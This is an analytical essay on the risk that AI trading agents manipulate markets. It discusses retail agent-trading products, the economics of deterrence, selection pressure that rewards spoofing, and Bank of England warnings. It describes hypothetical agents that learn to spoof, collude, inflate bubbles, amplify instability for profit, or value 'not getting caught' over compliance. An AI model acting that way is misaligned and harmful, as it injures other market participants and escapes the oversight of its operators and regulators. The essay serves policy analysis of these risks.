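Jonathan Hall (2024) of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, in his speech *Monsters in the deep?*, cites a Dutch regulator's survey of firms that trade with their own money. The firms commonly used machine learning, but mostly in simple statistical forms, using inputs such as recent price trends and the balance of orders in the book. Most of them thought reinforcement learning was promising. As Hall understood it, firms were also using deep learning to find trading signals, then putting them into simpler, more predictable programs.

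That arrangement limits what an agent can learn to do, since the part that learns never sends an order. It doesn't protect the firm from manipulation by others. Byrd's simulated spoofer exploited a program that traded on the balance of orders in the book.

The firms with the fastest automated trading mostly use programs that can place orders but can't write text. Most agents that can write aren't permitted to trade, although retail brokers have begun to combine writing and trading.

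### Customers who bring their own agents

On 27 May 2026 the US broker Robinhood began letting customers connect AI agents that trade shares for them. It later added options, and announced on 1 July that cryptocurrency would be next. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) lists similar products from Public in March, and from Coinbase and SoFi in June.

Robinhood treats the agents as third-party tools and states that it does not control, supervise or audit them. Customers accept all the risk of the trades. On 23 June, seven Democratic members of the House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC 13 questions about such products and asked for answers by 31 July. They wanted to know when an agent or its developer must register as a broker or adviser, and whether brokers could avoid their usual duties by calling the agents third-party tools. They also urged the SEC to revisit its 2023 proposal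 on conflicts of interest in predictive software, which it had withdrawn in 2025.

One customer's agent will rarely move the price of a large company's shares. But if 50,000 customers use agents built on the same model, and each agent puts $2,000 into the same share after reading the same story, together they buy $100 million of it. The lawmakers raised this kind of herding, which also gives a manipulator a reason to write such a story.

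An agent that the broker didn't supply may have access to the customer's email and social media accounts as well as the brokerage account. It could buy a thinly traded share in the morning and praise it online in the afternoon, and the broker would see only the purchase. A bank usually has separate departments for trading and publishing, and keeps records of both. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms, so the FCA seems to have noticed how widely the responsibility is spread.

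### When manipulation pays

Economists usually treat misconduct as a gamble. It pays on average when

gain > chance of being caught × (penalty + lost reputation)

Suppose a trading desk can make $10 million from a manipulative strategy, with a 10 per cent chance that a regulator will catch and punish the firm. Punishment would cost the firm $80 million in penalties and lost business. The trader responsible takes 30 per cent of the profit but, if the firm is punished, would lose a job worth $15 million in future pay.

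| | Gain | Loss if caught | Expected loss | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | $7 million | $80 million | $8 million | −$1 million |
| Trader | $3 million | $15 million | $1.5 million | +$1.5 million |
| Agent rewarded for trading profit | $10 million | None | None | +$10 million |

The expected penalty for manipulation outweighs the expected gain for this firm, but not for the trader. The penalty doesn't deter the agent unless the developers include it in the agent's reward.

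The 30 per cent share is realistic for at least one hedge fund. Butcher, in *Morning Coffee*, writes that a 29-year-old trader made more than $50 million for BlueCrest in a year, and that the fund's pay structure implies he or she may have kept $15 million. This is one anecdote about an unusually successful trader. Banks typically pay out a smaller share and hold some of it back for several years, which gives a trader more to lose.

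The threat of prison deters traders far more than the threat of losing a bonus. But prosecutors need evidence of intent, so a trader who spoofs by hand runs a much greater risk of prison than one whose agent has learned to spoof and who never asked how it made money.

**Fines and profits.** JPMorgan paid 5.3 times what it had gained from spoofing. If that ratio were typical, and the firm lost no business, manipulation would be profitable on average whenever the chance of punishment was below 19 per cent. The maximum US civil penalty for manipulating futures is three times the gain. If a firm paid that and also returned the gain, the threshold would be 25 per cent. Nobody knows the true chance, but Comerton-Forde and Putniņš estimated that regulators prosecute only a small fraction of manipulated closing prices. Delay also reduces what a fine costs the firm. At a discount rate of 10 per cent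 a year, a dollar due in five years costs 62 cents today.

Fines alone therefore probably don't deter manipulation that is hard to detect. Reputational damage could make up the difference, but the evidence suggests that it depends on who was harmed. In a 2017 article, John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo studied the share prices of firms that UK authorities had penalised. The reputational loss averaged nearly nine times the fine, but firms whose misconduct had harmed third parties, rather than their own customers or investors, suffered hardly any. The victims of spoofing are usually third parties, and a firm that trades only its own money has no customers to lose.

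Some banks have manipulated markets again after regulators caught them. In 2012 UBS signed an agreement that spared the parent bank from prosecution for rigging interest-rate benchmarks, but US prosecutors cancelled it in 2015 because of the bank's conduct in currency trading. JPMorgan's metals traders kept spoofing for about a year after the bank agreed to plead guilty in a currency-trading case.

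These cases show that large penalties don't always work, but penalties may still have some effect. A bank with thousands of traders will probably have another offender sooner or later, even if penalties deter most of them. Better figures exist for individual US financial advisers, who deal with clients rather than markets. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found in 2019 that advisers with a record of misconduct were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of all advisers with new misconduct lost their jobs, and 44 per cent of those who did found another job in the industry within a year.

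### Manipulation that nobody chooses

The deterrence condition assumes that somebody weighs up the gain and the risk. A firm can end up manipulating markets without anyone doing so.

One way firms can choose trading agents is to keep whichever earn the most. Capital moves towards the best performers and away from the rest. Hall calls this process autocatalytic because success attracts the money that makes further success possible. He watched it happen when computers took over trading on economic news. He applies the idea to programs that assess what assets are worth, where selection makes prices more accurate. But the same process would also reward an agent that profits by moving the price instead of by analysing assets well.

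Suppose 5 per cent of a firm's candidate strategies make some of their money by distorting prices, though nobody knows which ones, and that the distortion improves their results by one standard deviation on average. The firm keeps the best tenth of its strategies, develops variants of them, and repeats the process. If results follow a normal distribution and the variants use the same methods as the originals, the share that distorts prices grows from 5 to 18 per cent after one round, 52 per cent after two and 88 per cent after three.

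Those figures depend heavily on the size of the advantage. If distorting prices improved results by a tenth of a standard deviation, the share after three rounds would be about 8 per cent. Selection this weak is quite plausible for some methods, since spoofing produced small gains in Wang and Wellman's market. Selection also removes manipulative strategies that lose money.

The other way is by not looking. An investigation takes the time of skilled people, and if it finds manipulation, the firm has to give up a profitable strategy. The value of investigating to the firm is

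q × (pL − G) − c

where q is the chance that the strategy is manipulative, p the chance of being caught, L the loss if caught, G the firm's gain and c the cost of the investigation. With the figures in the table, pL is $8 million and G is $7 million. If q is 2 per cent, the investigation is worth $20,000 before costs, which would pay for very little of a specialist's time. If p fell from 10 to 8 per cent, the firm would be better off not knowing, even if finding out were free.

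This leaves out the people on the other side of the trades, who can lose far more than the manipulator gains. An investigation could therefore be worth millions to everyone else even if it isn't worth $20,000 to the firm.

Firms do have other reasons to examine their strategies. Hall points out that they share many of the regulators' worries for the sake of their own performance. A strategy that depends on misleading a particular group of rivals will stop working once those rivals change their software, so the firm would like to know about that dependence before it doubles the strategy's capital.

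In the UK survey, 94 per cent of firms reported having firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of their systems. Outside suppliers provided 53 per cent of the AI systems that firms considered highly important. According to 凤凰网, only 24 per cent of firms claimed to understand third-party systems in depth, and 81 per cent relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances. A firm in that position may miss manipulation without intending to ignore it.

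### What holds firms back

The most immediate restraint on a firm is the risk of losing its own money. A manipulator has to hold positions, and its deceptive orders may be filled. Automated trading can also lose money very fast. In August 2012, faulty software at the US firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders and lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes, which nearly destroyed the company. Firms that remember this will hesitate to let a new agent experiment in a live market, which is how it would discover manipulation. But the fear of large losses protects other traders much less once an agent has learned a cheap and reliable spoof.

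The threat of losing a licence can deter a firm more than a fine. A firm that expects to earn $100 million a year honestly in a market has a lot to lose from exclusion, even if the penalty for a particular offence is small. India's temporary ban on Jane Street, for example, threatened a business that had made far more than the sum in dispute. The threat strongly deters established firms, but it hardly deters a firm that can close and reopen under another name.

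Managers can also face personal consequences. UK rules make named senior managers responsible for parts of a bank's or trading firm's business, and firms must certify that the people who approve trading algorithms are fit to do so. Hall argues that a manager who chooses a complicated model over a simpler one is responsible for whatever the extra complexity does, even if the model behaves differently from the simplified explanation of it. If regulators enforced that standard, a trader would gain much less from not asking how an agent makes its money.

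**Limits on orders.** European rules require algorithmic traders to block orders with extreme prices, values or volumes, and to cap the number of messages they send. US brokers must apply comparable checks before orders reach an exchange. Such limits are cheap, work instantly and apply whatever the trader intends. They would have stopped Knight's program early, but they are a poor defence against spoofing because each order can look normal. The twelve deceptive gold bids at JPMorgan averaged 50 contracts each, the same size as the order the trader wanted filled.

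Limiting the total size of an agent's orders relative to the amount it is trying to trade on the other side would have blocked those bids. A market maker would need a looser limit because it has to keep orders on both sides.

**Human approval.** If a person spent one minute on each decision of an agent that acts every five seconds, approving one day's trading would take 78 hours. In the speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, accepts that keeping a person in the loop for every action is unlikely to be realistic. Jakubowski (2026) reports in *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales* that industry participants had told the Bank much the same in February. People can still usefully approve an agent's rare actions, such as entering a new market, publishing a post or changing its strategy.

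Surveillance software that searches for suspicious patterns can keep up with a trading agent, but it works only if somebody acts on its alerts. Neither Athena nor JPMorgan did so properly. A compliance department will find it harder to act on alerts if it reports to the head of trading or if its budget depends on trading profits.

If an agent pushes a price 2 per cent above an asset's value, rival firms can sell at the inflated price and wait for it to fall. If a rival recognises a spoof, it can accept the deceptive order before the spoofer cancels it. Rivals also complain to exchanges and testify in court. They are a powerful restraint in markets where many well-funded firms compete, but they need to know roughly what the asset is worth and have enough money to wait. In the simulations by Dou and colleagues, arbitrageurs were too weak to prevent bubbles. A rival may also find it more profitable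 to join a price rise than to oppose it.

### Where the restraints are weakest

Large banks have the most to lose because they need licences, clients and cheap funding, and they record their traders' messages. They also hold large amounts of derivatives, so rewarding an agent for the results of a whole portfolio would give it an unusually strong incentive to move settlement prices. As long as banks don't let agents decide trades, the greater danger is that an execution program learns an improper tactic within its narrow task and nobody asks why its prices are so good.

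Proprietary trading firms, which trade their own money, seem the most likely place for an agent to learn order-book manipulation. They trade fast enough to give a learning program thousands of results a day, they employ people who can build realistic simulators, and they have no clients who would leave after a scandal. But they risk their owners' capital and compete against firms that are very good at spotting spoofing. The Dutch survey suggests that most had not yet adopted this kind of learning, but the survey is at least two and a half years old.

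Retail users have no compliance staff, and most do not have enough money to move a price. Few will train an agent for thousands of rounds, so learned manipulation is unlikely to begin with them. It is easier to imagine deliberate misuse, such as asking an agent to promote a small company's shares from twenty accounts. That might make the user a few thousand dollars, which few regulators would spend months pursuing. The broker could detect some of this by comparing customers' trades with public posts, but Robinhood's position is that it is not responsible for supervising the agents.

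Crypto traders face the weakest restraints. Many tokens are thinly traded, so a small purchase moves the price, and anyone can open new accounts anonymously. Exchanges may also benefit from fake activity. *Crypto Wash Trading*, by Lin William Cong and co-authors, compared trade-size patterns on 29 exchanges with those normally found in genuine trading. It estimated that fake trades made up more than 70 per cent of reported volume on average on the unregulated exchanges, and found no sign of fake trading on the regulated ones. The data are from 2019, and the European Union has since extended its ban on market abuse to crypto-assets.

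The contrast between regulated and unregulated exchanges is good evidence that incentives and supervision matter more than technology, because traders on both could run the same bots. It isn't conclusive, since dishonest traders may prefer unregulated exchanges and would still be dishonest on regulated ones.

### What supervisors expect

The Bank of England has discussed this publicly more than most supervisors. In the 2024 speech, Hall imagined a trading program called Flo that profits by predicting other traders' behaviour rather than what assets are worth. Flo learns that it earns most when markets are unstable. It might then act to make instability more likely or to amplify a shock already under way. The incentive could go unnoticed on ordinary days and become apparent only in a crisis, when ordinary testing would no longer help.

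Hall recommended training such programs to follow the regulators' rule book, testing them alongside other agents, and searching for conditions in which they amplify shocks. He said the tests should distinguish an agent that values compliance from one that values "just not getting caught". Firms would have to repeat the tests, because an agent that keeps learning can forget the rules or change in response to other agents.

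In April 2025 the whole Financial Policy Committee adopted the central idea in its report on AI in the financial system. The committee warned that models might learn that they profit from stress events, and might act to make such events more likely. It also raised the possibility of collusion or manipulation that the human manager neither intended nor knew about.

Neither document describes a case of this happening. Hall called his analysis an extended thought experiment and said the risks came from possible future uses, not from anything he saw in the market. He drew on his years as a trader and on the collusion study by Dou and colleagues. Later research has made his argument somewhat stronger, because agents in Dou's second study learned to create bubbles and then sell into them. But inflating the price of one simulated asset is still far from working out how to set off a crisis and keep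 the profits through it.

In October 2025, Hall told members of Parliament that the Bank of England then saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). Parliament's Treasury Committee accused the Bank of a "wait-and-see" approach. Breeden rejected the charge in a letter published in April 2026 and described the Bank's scenario analysis and simulations (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026).

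By June the tone was more urgent. Breeden said in the speech that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, citing a review by practitioners, but that this "could change quickly". The concern was that agents might respond in the same way to the same trigger, or that their objectives might drift from the original ones. Breeden suggested that firms might build public-policy goals into their agents' objectives. In November, Hall warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers, according to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026).

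The committee's latest assessment, in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), came two weeks later. It says that recent incidents illustrate how hard it is to align and control both single agents and groups of them. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) adds that the committee thought the use of agents in systemically important functions was limited, and wanted safeguards to grow with the agents' authority. The committee also noted that harm could arise even when every agent was doing what its owner intended.

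These judgments deserve some weight because supervisors see confidential information about firms that researchers don't. They are better evidence about how many agents firms have deployed than about what the agents have learned, because a firm can easily tell the Bank whether an agent has permission to trade, but can report that it manipulates prices only if the firm has checked.

The Bank of England's task is financial stability, so it worries most about many firms selling at once, while the FCA polices market abuse. That focus shows in Project Logos, which the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, launched in June 2026 with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. Language-model agents manage portfolios in a simulated market (BIS, 2026). The project has five aims: to observe the agents, compare them with rule-based programs, find out what makes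 them act alike, see whether they amplify stress, and try ways of changing their behaviour.

Manipulation isn't on the list. An agent might still attempt it, but only if the market makes it profitable and the agent can take the necessary actions. The researchers could test for it with little extra work by giving some agents a contract whose payout depends on the closing price, and others a way to publish messages that the rest can read. They could then compare how those agents trade with how the same models trade without the contract or the messages.
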